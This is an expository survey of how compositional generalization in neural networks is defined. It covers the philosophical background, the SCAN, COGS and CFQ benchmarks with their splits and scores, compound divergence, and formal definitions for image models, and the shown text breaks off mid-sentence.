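# Compositional generalization in neural networks: how it is defined, and why definitions tied to one task fall short

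## What does it mean to generalize to new combinations of familiar concepts?

A learner shows compositional generalization when it succeeds on new combinations of concepts, having met each concept in other combinations. For example, a learner that has seen red circles and blue squares might then correctly name or draw a blue circle. Most current research on the subject concerns neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, but philosophers and psychologists first asked whether people generalize this way.

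Much of the practical interest comes from how many combinations training can leave out. *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* (2026) starts with two factors that shift one at a time in training and together in the test. With ten such factors, a training set that contains the base setting and each single shift covers 11 of the 1,024 possible settings. Real datasets have the same gaps. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) point out in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that even LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images from the web, rarely or never pairs "tiny" with "seat" or "melted" with "apple".

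### A grid with one cell held out

The standard small example is a grid of three colors by three shapes. A network is trained on pictures from eight of the cells and then tested on pictures from the ninth.

| | circle | square | triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | seen | seen | seen |
| blue | **tested** | seen | seen |
| green | seen | seen | seen |

The concepts here are the six things that get combined: red, blue, green, circle, square and triangle. Uselis and colleagues instead use "concept" only for a whole dimension, such as color, and call red a "concept value". The combination rule determines how the concepts form the whole. In this case, the rule is "draw the outline of the shape and fill it with the color". A task can run in either direction. A classifier receives the picture and names the color and shape, while an image generator receives the two labels and produces the picture.

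A split divides the data into a training part and a test part. This one puts every blue circle in the test part. The support of a distribution is the set of combinations with positive probability, so the training support has eight cells, the test support has one, and they do not overlap. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) bases its formal definition on this lack of overlap. A small blue cube counts as a test of compositional generalization only if its probability in training is zero, and the rules that produce images and labels must stay the same in both parts. Taken literally, this defines a kind of test rather than a learner's success on it.

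Testing on new pictures from the eight seen cells, such as a red circle in a new position, is called in-distribution testing, while testing on the blue circle is called out-of-distribution testing. Accuracy on the two can differ widely. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, on grids like this. One model had to draw a requested number of objects of a requested shape. It scored 100% on combinations from training. On unseen combinations, it got the shape right 10% of the time and the count right 46% of the time, although training had covered three quarters of the grid.

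Besides non-overlapping supports, a fair test needs training data that includes every individual value. If the training data held no blue objects, the blue circle would test an unknown color rather than an unknown pairing. Sethi and colleagues therefore choose their training cells so that every value appears in at least one of them, and they score new pairings separately from values outside the training range. On unseen pairings, a model trained on position and size reached 100% accuracy for position and 99.7% for size. When the requested position lay outside the training range, accuracy fell to 3.7% for position and 8.9% for size, even though the sizes were familiar. Averaging the two kinds of test into one score would hide this difference.

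Whether a network succeeds on held-out combinations also depends partly on its training data. With about 15,000 training images in each case, accuracy on unseen color-and-shape pairs was near 40% when each shape appeared in an average of two training combinations, and reached 100% when the average was six or more. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

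### Language, representation and learner

Writers use "compositional" to describe different things. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large pretrained models, applies the word to a model's architecture, computation, training, data and internal representations. A definition makes sense only after we separate three notions: the compositionality of a language or dataset, the compositionality of a network's representations, and compositional generalization, which is something a learner does.

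A language can be compositional even if its speakers are not. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans about a toy language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for joining a name to a predicate, while another might have memorized the meaning of each sentence separately. No quiz on those 100 sentences could tell the speakers apart, but a test with a new name could. If both are taught the sentence Fz, where z is the new name, the first speaker should also understand Gz and Hz, which combine z with other familiar predicates, and the second should not. Evans proposed this test as evidence about a speaker's inner system, and it has the same form as the held-out cell of the grid.

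Representations are the patterns of activity, usually written as vectors, that a network computes from its input. In one simple form of compositionality, the vector for "blue circle" is the sum of a vector for "blue" and a vector for "circle". Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network's representations have this form, two training combinations per concept suffice for perfect performance on all the rest. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) gives a more general account, which requires that the representation can be redescribed as a simple function of strings of recombinable symbols. Both accounts describe what is inside the network, but earlier work reviewed by Uselis and colleagues found that structured representations do not automatically lead to compositional generalization.

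Some researchers let networks invent their own codes for exchanging messages, then test whether more compositional codes go with better generalization. The result may depend on the test. *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022) argues that a missing correlation means little when the test items resemble the training items, because a learner can do well on those without recombining anything. This seems right, and it applies to the grid too. A network that stored eight separate patterns could do well on new pictures from the eight cells in its training data.

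### The principle of compositionality

The oldest notion of compositionality applies to languages. According to the principle of compositionality, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Philosophers often call this "Frege's principle", after the German logician Gottlob Frege, but Russin and colleagues note that his former student Rudolf Carnap was the first to formulate it explicitly. Frege did give the main reason for believing it. People understand sentences they have never heard, and Frege thought this possible only because they can build the sense of a sentence from parts that correspond to words.

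Carnap had artificial languages in mind. Richard Montague, who saw no important theoretical difference between those and natural languages, gave the principle its usual mathematical form in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets it out as follows. Let F be a rule of syntax that builds a complex expression from the expressions e₁ to eₖ, and let m be the function that assigns meanings. The language is compositional if for every such F there is an operation G on meanings with

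m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ)).

Mathematically, m is a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves structure. For example, one rule joins "Caesar" to "conquered Gaul". The corresponding operation on meanings, G, takes the man Caesar and the set of those who conquered Gaul, and returns "true" if the man is in the set. Because m is a homomorphism, swapping synonyms such as "book thief" and "biblioklept" cannot change what a sentence means.

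The formula includes no learner or training data, and it is weaker than it looks (some results even suggest that it is empty without further assumptions about syntax and meaning). In a language where "blue square" and "blue triangle" mean what they do in English but "blue circle" means a green triangle, the meaning of the whole is still a function of the color and the shape, though an irregular one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, a language exactly like English except that two unrelated sentences have swapped meanings. That language passes Montague's test, although intuitively it is not compositional. The main difficulty for a learner is that eight cells of the grid fit the regular rule and the irregular one equally well, so a learner that gets the ninth right must in some way favor the regular rule.

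### Systematicity, productivity and the argument of 1988

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988), which applied these ideas to neural networks, presents a stricter version of the principle that rules out such irregularities. It requires a word to make roughly the same contribution to meaning in every expression where it occurs. Idioms are the exception, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean does not help anyone understand that a man who kicked the bucket has died.

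Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units. They defended the "classical" view that thinking operates on symbols with internal structure, much as a computer program does. They began with two features of human thought and language.

Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. In principle, a speaker can keep adding clauses to "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" without limit. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought productivity alone ruled out connectionism, because adding memory to a network changes its structure, whereas a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, only needs more tape. But their opponents denied that human abilities are unbounded, so Fodor and Pylyshyn relied mainly on a premise that is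 harder to deny.

Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with learning a language by memorizing a huge phrase book. Someone who did that could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They argue that native speakers are never like that. They make the same claim about thought, and about animals. In their example, an animal that can learn to pick the picture where the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

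How far systematicity extends is uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether everyone who understands "within an hour" and "without a watch" also understands "within a watch". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cautions that systematicity does not by itself establish compositionality, even though compositionality may explain it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly accept that neural networks can behave systematically, though their argument is often misremembered as denying it. A network can be built so that it has a unit for "John loves Mary" only if it also has one for "Mary loves John", but they argue that nothing in the architecture requires this. As they describe connectionist networks, each unit is atomic, whatever label the modeler gives it, so a network with only one of the two units is just as legitimate. If all minds are systematic, a theory of mind has to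 name the mechanism that makes them so, not just stipulate the result. On the classical view, minds are systematic because the two thoughts consist of the same parts combined under the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn knew of no other mechanism. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the psychological level, though a network might serve as the hardware on which a classical system runs.

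The replies mostly concern the word "requires". Russin and colleagues report David Chalmers's objection that the argument relies on features all networks share. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a classical system, so the argument would prove that such a network is unsystematic too. Another reply applies the same demand to symbolic systems. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, recount an example from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, a Turing machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but never "Mary loves John". Its representations have parts that keep their meanings, but the machine is still not systematic. This example seems right, and if it is, symbolic structure does not guarantee systematicity either, and something else has to, whether the program or, for a network, the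 training.

Experiments therefore bear on the 1988 argument less directly than many papers imply. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed for networks that get the blue circle right, so one such network does not refute them, and a failure by one network does not prove them right. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how early tests on synthetic datasets generally found a gap between training and test performance, and how many transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have since scored well on such tests. One proposed explanation for their success is meta-learning, in which practice on many related tasks teaches a network to recombine familiar concepts.

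### Three questions for any definition

Compositional generalization looks easy to define in the grid because whoever draws the grid has already decided what the concepts are, how they combine and what counts as new. Other tasks don't come with these choices made, so a definition has to specify each one.

Whether a combination is new depends on what counts as a concept. A network receives pixels, and the experimenter chooses to describe them as "blue" or "circle". With a continuous quantity such as size, it is unclear where one concept ends and the next begins. Sethi and colleagues train on whole-number radii and treat a radius of 12.5 pixels as a new value between familiar ones, not as a new combination. The problem also arises in language. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that "chicken" is ambiguous, with one meaning in "feed the chicken" and another in "chicken to eat". Someone who took it for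 a single concept that shifts with context would count the combinations differently.

The rules for combining concepts range from simple to complex. Filling a shape with a color is among the simplest. The rule for "good" is harder. A good book is good to read, while a good rest leaves one refreshed, so the rule has to include what people want from books and from rests. Rules for pictures can also require something that the individual concepts don't specify. For example, a drawing of five squares has to keep the squares apart, which is not part of the meaning of "five" or "square." In the shape-and-count experiment, most of the failed drawings showed objects that touched and merged into one.

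Whether a test combination counts as new depends on how the data are split. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, compares two splits of SCAN, a miniature language of commands such as "jump twice and run". Under a random split, the test command "look around left twice and jump right twice" is new, but the training data contain both halves of it. Under a stricter split, "jump" appears in training only on its own, and every longer command containing it is in the test set. Novelty can also vary in degree. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) separates test combinations that differ from the nearest seen one by a single factor from those that differ by two. If the training data include a blue square, a blue circle is an example of the easier kind, because only the shape differs.

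Definitions also differ on whether "unseen" means absent or merely rare. The definition based on supports requires a combination to have a probability of exactly zero in training, while *Nonlinear Representation Learning in Deep Generative Models for Out-of-distribution Generation* accepts combinations that were extremely unlikely to appear. Anyone can check which combinations were missing from a grid of nine cells, but when a language model has been trained on a massive body of text, it is difficult to tell whether a correct answer came from recombining known parts or from a memorized construction.

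## How is it defined for language and semantic parsing?

Semantic parsing turns a sentence into a formal expression of its meaning, such as a logical formula, a database query or a list of actions. It suits research on compositional generalization because researchers can write a grammar that generates both the sentences and the correct outputs. They then know which concepts each sentence contains, and they can keep chosen combinations out of the training data.

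The task also stays close to Montague's principle, because the network has to learn the function m that assigns meanings to expressions. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes a narrow sense of compositional generalization based on this idea, in which a model learns the mapping from sentence structures to logical formulas and can then interpret structures it has never seen. The paper adds that researchers usually use the term more loosely. The three best-known datasets, SCAN, COGS and CFQ, differ most in what counts as new.

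### SCAN: one dataset, several kinds of novelty

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, which pairs each of 20,910 commands with its one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump twice and walk" becomes JUMP JUMP WALK. The concepts are the 13 words of the command language, and the combination rule is a short list of translations. "X twice" means doing the actions for X two times, and "X after Y" means doing the actions for Y before those for X.

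The split determines what counts as new. The table shows exact-match accuracy for a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads a command word by word and updates a running summary of it. The two "around right" splits come from *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018), and the others come from Lake and Baroni.

| Split | Missing from training | Example from the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
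| random | a random fifth of all commands | "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" | 99.7% |
| held-out word, "turn left" | all longer commands with "turn left" | "turn left twice" | 90.0% |
| held-out word, "jump" | all longer commands with "jump" | "jump twice" | 0.08% |
| one verb in a template | all commands with "jump around right" | "jump around right" | 98.43% |
| whole template | "around right" with any verb | "walk around right" | 2.46% |
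| length | all commands that need more than 22 actions | "jump around left thrice" | 13.8% |

The random split is easy because the network can join halves of commands that appeared in training. Even when Lake and Baroni trained the network on only 2% of the commands, every test phrase without "and" or "after" was in the training set.

The split holds out both commands in the same way, but their results were very different because of the outputs in the training data. A network never trained on "turn left" inside a longer command is still trained on many sequences that contain the action LTURN, because "walk left" also produces it. JUMP appears only when "jump" stands alone. The network did not learn that "jump" is the same sort of word as "run". Lake and Baroni found that its vector for "run" was close to its vector for "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73), but the nearest neighbor of "jump"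 had a similarity of only 0.15.

Loula and colleagues therefore consider the "jump" split mostly a test of learning a new word quickly, and only secondarily of composition. This explains the near-zero score, but it may not explain the results when Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training data. Accuracy rose to 38.3% with eight of these commands and 88.4% with 32. A learner that had learned from eight commands that "jump" behaves like "walk" should not have needed 24 more.

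The template split removes the problem of new words, because "around" and "right" are both frequent in training, though never together. The network almost always failed to combine them. Once it had seen "around right" with a single verb, it handled other verbs nearly perfectly, so the difficulty lay in combining the two words rather than in adding a new verb. However, the training data do not strictly determine what "around right" means. A learner has to assume that "right" mirrors "left" here as it does elsewhere, much as a learner of the color-and-shape grid has to favor the regular rule.

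The length split concerns productivity, and its test commands need 24 to 48 actions. When Lake and Baroni forced the network to produce the correct number of actions, its accuracy rose from 13.8% to 23.6%, and the accuracy of the network that did best on this split rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. So part of the difficulty is knowing when to stop, which has little to do with the meanings of the words. But length does not explain every failure. When Loula and colleagues held out the short commands of the form "run right" and left longer ones such as "run opposite right" in training, accuracy was 23.49%.

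A SCAN score is therefore hard to interpret unless you know the split. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization. What counts as a concept is also debatable. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) works with templates that contain fixed words and empty slots. If a template such as "_ around right" counts as a concept, then the split that withholds the whole template breaks the usual requirement that every concept appear in training.

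### COGS: new roles and new structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wanted a test closer to natural language. Their dataset pairs English sentences with logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

Here x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and the cat is the agent, meaning it does the smiling. The subscripts give the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero. In other formulas, "theme" marks whatever undergoes the event, such as a cake that someone eats.

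The concepts in COGS include phrase structures as well as words, and the combination rule is a grammar that determines the formula for each sentence. Kim and Linzen count a combination as novel only if the word or phrase never appears in that grammatical role in training. A single training set of 24,155 examples omits all the combinations to be tested, and each of 21 groups of 1,000 test sentences targets one kind of missing combination.

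Eighteen of the groups require lexical generalization, in which a known word appears in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but then appears as an object in "The baby liked the hedgehog". *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates, because the rest of the formula has a familiar shape.

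The other three groups require structural generalization, in which the sentence has a new shape. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and as subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). In the other two, clauses or modifiers are nested up to two deep in training and three to twelve deep in the test.

All the networks Kim and Linzen trained scored 96–99% on new sentences of the kinds found in training. On the 21 groups, a transformer averaged 35% and two types of LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. Scores for structural generalization were between 0% and 2%. Lexical scores varied widely. The transformer reached 99% when a verb changed from active to passive and 87% when a common noun moved from object to subject, but only 31% when one moved from subject to object. Training it on 100 sentences for each held-out word instead of one raised its average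 to 63%, but the structural scores stayed at zero.

Kim and Linzen concluded that combining structures is harder for these networks than putting words in new roles. Moisio and colleagues dispute this and attribute the gap to the data, which contain many different words but few different structures. They measure "type diversity", the number of ways a grammar can build a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another. When Moisio and colleagues varied this diversity in COGS-like data and in SCAN, it correlated equally with accuracy on lexical and structural tests. If they are right, the original scores reflect the COGS data at least as much as the abilities of transformers.

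Researchers also disagree about whether the structural tests are fair. Geiger and colleagues consider a training set fair only if it shows each operation with every kind of argument it will later receive. All three structural groups fail this criterion. In the group with modified subjects, for example, no training sentence has a modified noun phrase as its subject. Moisio and colleagues discuss the criterion and find it too strict. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that the test with modified subjects may be harder than what children face, because children do hear a few modified subjects. They found 13 in a sample of speech to children, compared with over 100 modified objects.

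In *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026) worked out, without training a network, what a learner would have to treat as equivalent for each kind of test sentence to follow from the training data. They recorded which words occur in which grammatical positions, then merged some positions so that a word seen in one was allowed in the others. A test sentence is "covered" if every word is allowed in its position and the training data support the merged structure.

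The required assumptions varied widely between groups. For six groups in which a verb changes its construction, 88–90% of the sentences were covered without merging anything. For seven in which a noun changes its role, coverage rose from zero to at least 99.8% once agent, theme and recipient counted as the same role. Five groups with words that appear in training only in isolation also needed broad word classes. Even with all these assumptions, only 22% of the sentences with deeply nested modifiers were covered. An average over the 21 groups therefore mixes several abilities, even though all the groups meet the same strict definition of novelty.

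### CFQ: measuring how new a test is

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, took another approach. They did not choose a particular combination to hold out, but measured how much the combinations in the training and test data differ overall. Their dataset, CFQ, has 239,357 questions, mostly about films, and a query for each in SPARQL, a language for searching databases. With a placeholder for the person's name, "Was M0 a screenwriter" becomes

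`select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

Keysers and colleagues call the concepts "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". The atoms are the 443 rules that generate the questions and queries, including rules for words like "directed" and for question patterns. A compound is a group of linked rule applications. Each rule works the same way wherever it applies, and how the rules are linked determines the query.

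A good split, on this account, keeps the distribution of atoms nearly the same in training and test while making the distribution of compounds as different as possible. To compare two distributions, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

Here pₖ is the share of item k in the training data, qₖ is its share in the test data, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If the two distributions are identical, each term equals pₖ and the sum is 1. If they have no items in common, every term is zero. Subtracting the coefficient from 1 therefore gives a divergence between 0 and 1:

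atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅ (computed over atoms)

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁ (computed over compounds)

The exponents differ because the two comparisons have different purposes. For atoms, α = 0.5 treats training and test alike and penalizes any mismatch. For compounds, Keysers and colleagues cared more about whether a compound occurs in training than about how often, so they used α = 0.1, because even a small share raised to that power stays fairly large.

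Suppose a compound makes up 25% of the test data but only 1% of the training data. If it also made up 25% of the training data, it would add 0.25 to the coefficient. With α = 0.1, it still adds 0.01^0.1 × 0.25^0.9, or about 0.18, while with α = 0.5 it would add only 0.05. As α approaches zero, compound divergence approaches the share of the test data made up of compounds that never occur in training.

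Four invented sentences show how the measure works. Suppose the training data are "Red foxes sleep" and "Gray owls hunt", and the test data are "Red foxes hunt" and "Gray owls sleep". To keep things simple, let the atoms be words and the compounds be pairs of neighboring words, all with equal weight. Each of the six words makes up one sixth of both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 6 × 1/6 = 0. The pairs differ:

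| Pair | Share in training | Share in test | Adds to the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| red foxes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| gray owls | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| foxes sleep | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| owls hunt | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| foxes hunt | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| owls sleep | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The coefficient is 1/2, so the compound divergence is 0.5. If both fox sentences go in training and both owl sentences go in the test, no pairs overlap, and the compound divergence rises to 1. But then "sleep" and "hunt" are the only shared words, each with a share of one sixth on both sides, so the atom divergence is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. This split would mostly test unknown words. Keysers and colleagues rule out such splits by keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02.

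The calculation for CFQ also avoids counting nested compounds twice. A small compound that almost always occurs inside the same larger one gets a weight close to zero. An algorithm designed to maximize compound divergence within the limit on atom divergence then assigns questions to training or test one at a time. The resulting "maximum compound divergence" splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0 for a random split.

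An LSTM and two kinds of transformer scored 97–99% on a random split of CFQ. On the splits with maximum compound divergence, they averaged 15–19%, despite about 96,000 training examples. On similar splits of SCAN, they averaged 1–6%. Across many splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11–22%.

This definition makes novelty a matter of degree. In COGS a combination is either new or not, whereas a CFQ split can be half new, like the first split of the fox and owl sentences. Divergence is a property of the whole split, so many individual test questions may still contain familiar compounds. Kim and Linzen object that such a split need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. Splits with nearly the same divergence can also differ considerably in difficulty. The three maximum-divergence splits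 of CFQ all have divergences between 0.69 and 0.72, yet the networks scored 29–37% on the first, roughly twice their average over all three.

Moisio and colleagues object, more basically, that compound divergence is computed from the inputs alone or the outputs alone, and so leaves out the mapping between them. If someone randomly reassigned the queries to the questions, a divergence computed on the questions would stay the same, even though there would be no rule left to learn. Compound divergence can be used to measure how unfamiliar the combinations are, but only for a task already known to be compositional.

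### Results from 2025 and 2026

Small standard networks trained from scratch still fail some of the original tests. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer transformers scored zero on the "jump" split of SCAN under every training schedule tried. More specialized systems do much better. MIRAGE, from *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), reached 99.59% on SCAN after training on randomly generated grammars, without any SCAN examples.

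On COGS, the system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) scored 100% on all 18 lexical groups, by a measure the paper calls "type exact match". It failed only one of the 21 groups, the one with modified subjects, where it scored 0%. The paper attributes this failure to the training data, which lack the operation of placing a modified noun phrase to the left of the verb. Geiger and colleagues would call such a gap unfair.

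Large pretrained language models have changed results most on CFQ. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared two ways of training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token of the correct output. In their reinforcement learning method, the model first goes through a round of fine-tuning and then produces eight complete outputs for each input. Each output gets a reward of 1 if it is entirely correct and 0 otherwise, and training makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. The table gives exact-match accuracy in percent.

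| Test | Llama, fine-tuning | Llama, reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuning | Qwen, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| CFQ, average of three maximum-divergence splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but most of the gains were small. A second reward, which gave partial credit for the right concepts and the right structure, brought Llama to 23.4% on the length split, only slightly above the best result from 2017. Fu and Liu also let the models make ten attempts at each command in this split. The fine-tuned model and the model trained with the simple reward each got at least one attempt right for 23.8% of the commands. Reinforcement learning seems mainly to have made the models more likely to give correct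 answers that they could already produce.

Comparisons with the older scores need care, partly because the pretraining data may have included the same words and structures. Fu and Liu also list 3,000 test examples for COGS, while Kim and Linzen's 21 groups contain 21,000. On the "turn left" split, both models did worse than the small LSTM from 2017, which scored 90%.

Another way to handle longer tasks is to change what the network processes. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) study harnesses, the software that controls what text a language model receives and what happens to its output. In the harness they favor, the long input stays outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the input into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model. Each call involves a familiar kind of input, even though the whole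 task may be unlike anything in training. They call this property "locally in-distribution".

They trained on short tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With this harness, performance on the long versions closely followed performance in training, which was not true of the same model without a harness. The tasks involve finding and processing information in long inputs, so the results are not directly comparable with the length split of SCAN. The network succeeds partly because it never has to handle the new length itself, so whether this counts as compositional generalization depends on whether we define the learner as the network alone or the network with its harness.

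### What the definitions presuppose

All three datasets depend on a known grammar, discrete symbols and one correct output for each input. Their designers chose these conditions deliberately. Keysers and colleagues, for instance, made sure that each name refers to one thing and that no question has two possible structures. In ordinary language, idioms and context-dependent meanings make each condition harder to meet. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) addresses these features in two of its five tests.

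Without a known grammar, we can't tell which combinations are new. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example "it's raining cats and dogs". A grammar has to list this phrase as a unit with its own meaning, or it will produce a formula about falling animals. Once the phrase is listed as a unit, someone who knows only "rain", "cats" and "dogs" has not learned any of the relevant concepts, so a failure to understand it would show a gap in vocabulary rather than a failure to generalize.

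Kim and Linzen point out that verb patterns also have exceptions. English allows "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book". COGS includes only verbs that allow both patterns, so a network that assumed that every verb allows both would lose no points.

Context also complicates the grammar. Sinha and colleagues give the example of two true sentences, X and Y, where "Peter thinks X" may be true while "Peter thinks Y" is false, because Peter knows only about X. A rule for "thinks" based only on whether the inner sentence is true would wrongly give the two claims about Peter the same truth value. The grammar therefore needs a meaning for the inner sentence that is richer than its truth value, and different choices of that meaning lead to different concepts and combination rules.

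Calculating atom divergence requires counting how often each concept occurs, which discrete symbols make possible. The count assumes that a word expresses the same concept each time. Counting the "cats" of the idiom together with other cats overstates how much the training data show about cats. As with "chicken", it can also be unclear whether a context-dependent word expresses one concept or two. In another example from Sinha and colleagues, "The pizza is so good, I hate this place!", "hate" helps to express enthusiasm. The sentence may contain an unknown atom if this is a separate concept from ordinary hating, but it is a new compound of known atoms if the concept is the same. The divergence of a split would therefore depend on that decision as well as on the text.

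The assumption that a sentence has one correct output fails when the sentence has more than one reading. "It's raining cats and dogs" could be literally true in a children's story. In "The cat ate the cookie on the mat beside the table", the grammar of COGS always attaches "on the mat" to the cookie, but many readers would think it describes where the cat was eating. Exact-match scoring counts the second reading as an error.

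Even a sentence with one meaning can have several correct formulas. *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) notes that exact matching treats "p and q" as different from "q and p" and penalizes renamed variables. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the COGS formulas strongly affect the scores. Its revised benchmark compares formulas as graphs, so order and variable names do not matter. However, a sentence with two meanings would still need two correct answers.

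## How is it defined for images?

Research on images usually replaces the grammar with a rendering program. It takes a value for each of several factors, such as shape, color, size and position, and draws the matching picture. Because researchers choose the factors, they can control the combinations just as they can with a grammar. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes this standard setting as limited because the basic factors are known and only their recombinations are new.

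### What the training data leave out

The definition based on non-overlapping supports comes from *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, in which Camposampiero and colleagues separate the factors that a task asks about from the rest. In their example, an object with a certain size, shape and hue stands on a colored floor in front of a colored wall. The network has to name only the object's size, shape and hue, so only those three factors matter. If P_train and P_test are the distributions over combinations of the relevant values, the definition requires

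supp(P_train) ∩ supp(P_test) = ∅.

The color-and-shape grid meets this condition. A red circle in a new position does not count as a new combination, because the task does not involve position. If it did, the same picture might count. Whether a combination is new therefore depends partly on the question asked about the picture.

The condition sets no minimum for how much a test combination must share with the training data, so Camposampiero and colleagues add one. Let I be the number of relevant factors, and let κ be the number of values that a test combination shares with the closest training combination. Non-overlapping supports guarantee that κ is at most I − 1. The fuller definition requires

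c ≤ κ ≤ I − 1,

where the researcher chooses c. Suppose the test image shows a small blue cube. With c = 2, training must include something that differs from it in only one factor, such as a small blue sphere. With c = 1, the closest training example may share just one value, as a small red sphere does. Tests with c = 1 are harder to pass by accident. A network that had fused size and shape into a single feature, "small cube", could still succeed if it had seen small cubes in other colors, but a split with c = 1 can remove those as well.

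Even this version does not guarantee that every value in the test appeared in training. If the grid's training data contained no blue objects, the blue circle would still share its shape with the red circle, so κ would be 1 and the test would qualify. The paper's informal description requires known concepts, but the formula does not enforce this.

### Two objects on a canvas

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, make that requirement exact. They treat compositionality as a property of the process that generates the data. An image x = f(z) has a compositional representation if

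f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K)).

In the main example there are two objects, so K = 2. Each z_k contains the position, shape, size and color of one object. The component function φ_k draws that object on its own canvas, and the composition function C overlays the canvases. A concept here is a whole object, not a single value such as "red".

The equation has the same form as Montague's principle, and by itself it rules out just as little. Any function f satisfies it if each φ_k copies its input and C generates the whole image. Only the conditions that Wiedemer and colleagues add restrict f.

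The main one is compositional support. If P is the training distribution and Q the test distribution, then for every component k,

supp P(z_k) = supp Q(z_k).

Every object in the test must also appear in training, but it can appear there with any other objects. Unlike the definition of Camposampiero and colleagues, this definition allows training and test to overlap. In the main experiment, Q covers all pairs of objects, while in P at least one object in each pair has a fixed base form, such as an orange triangle or a red circle. In the grid, this would be like training on one full row and one full column, which make up five of the nine cells.

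It is easiest to see why this can be enough when the canvases simply add up, so that f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂). Suppose the test asks for a blue square with a green heart. Training includes each of them with the other object's base form, and it includes the two base forms together. Pixel by pixel,

f(square, heart) = f(square, circle) + f(triangle, heart) − f(triangle, circle).

The unwanted circle and triangle cancel out, so any model that also adds two canvases and fits the three training pictures must get the fourth right. A model without this structure could fit the same three pictures and draw anything for the fourth.

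The theorem extends this reasoning to other composition functions. It assumes that the learned function f̂ uses the same C as f and divides its input into the same components. If f̂ matches f perfectly on P, it also matches f on Q, provided that:

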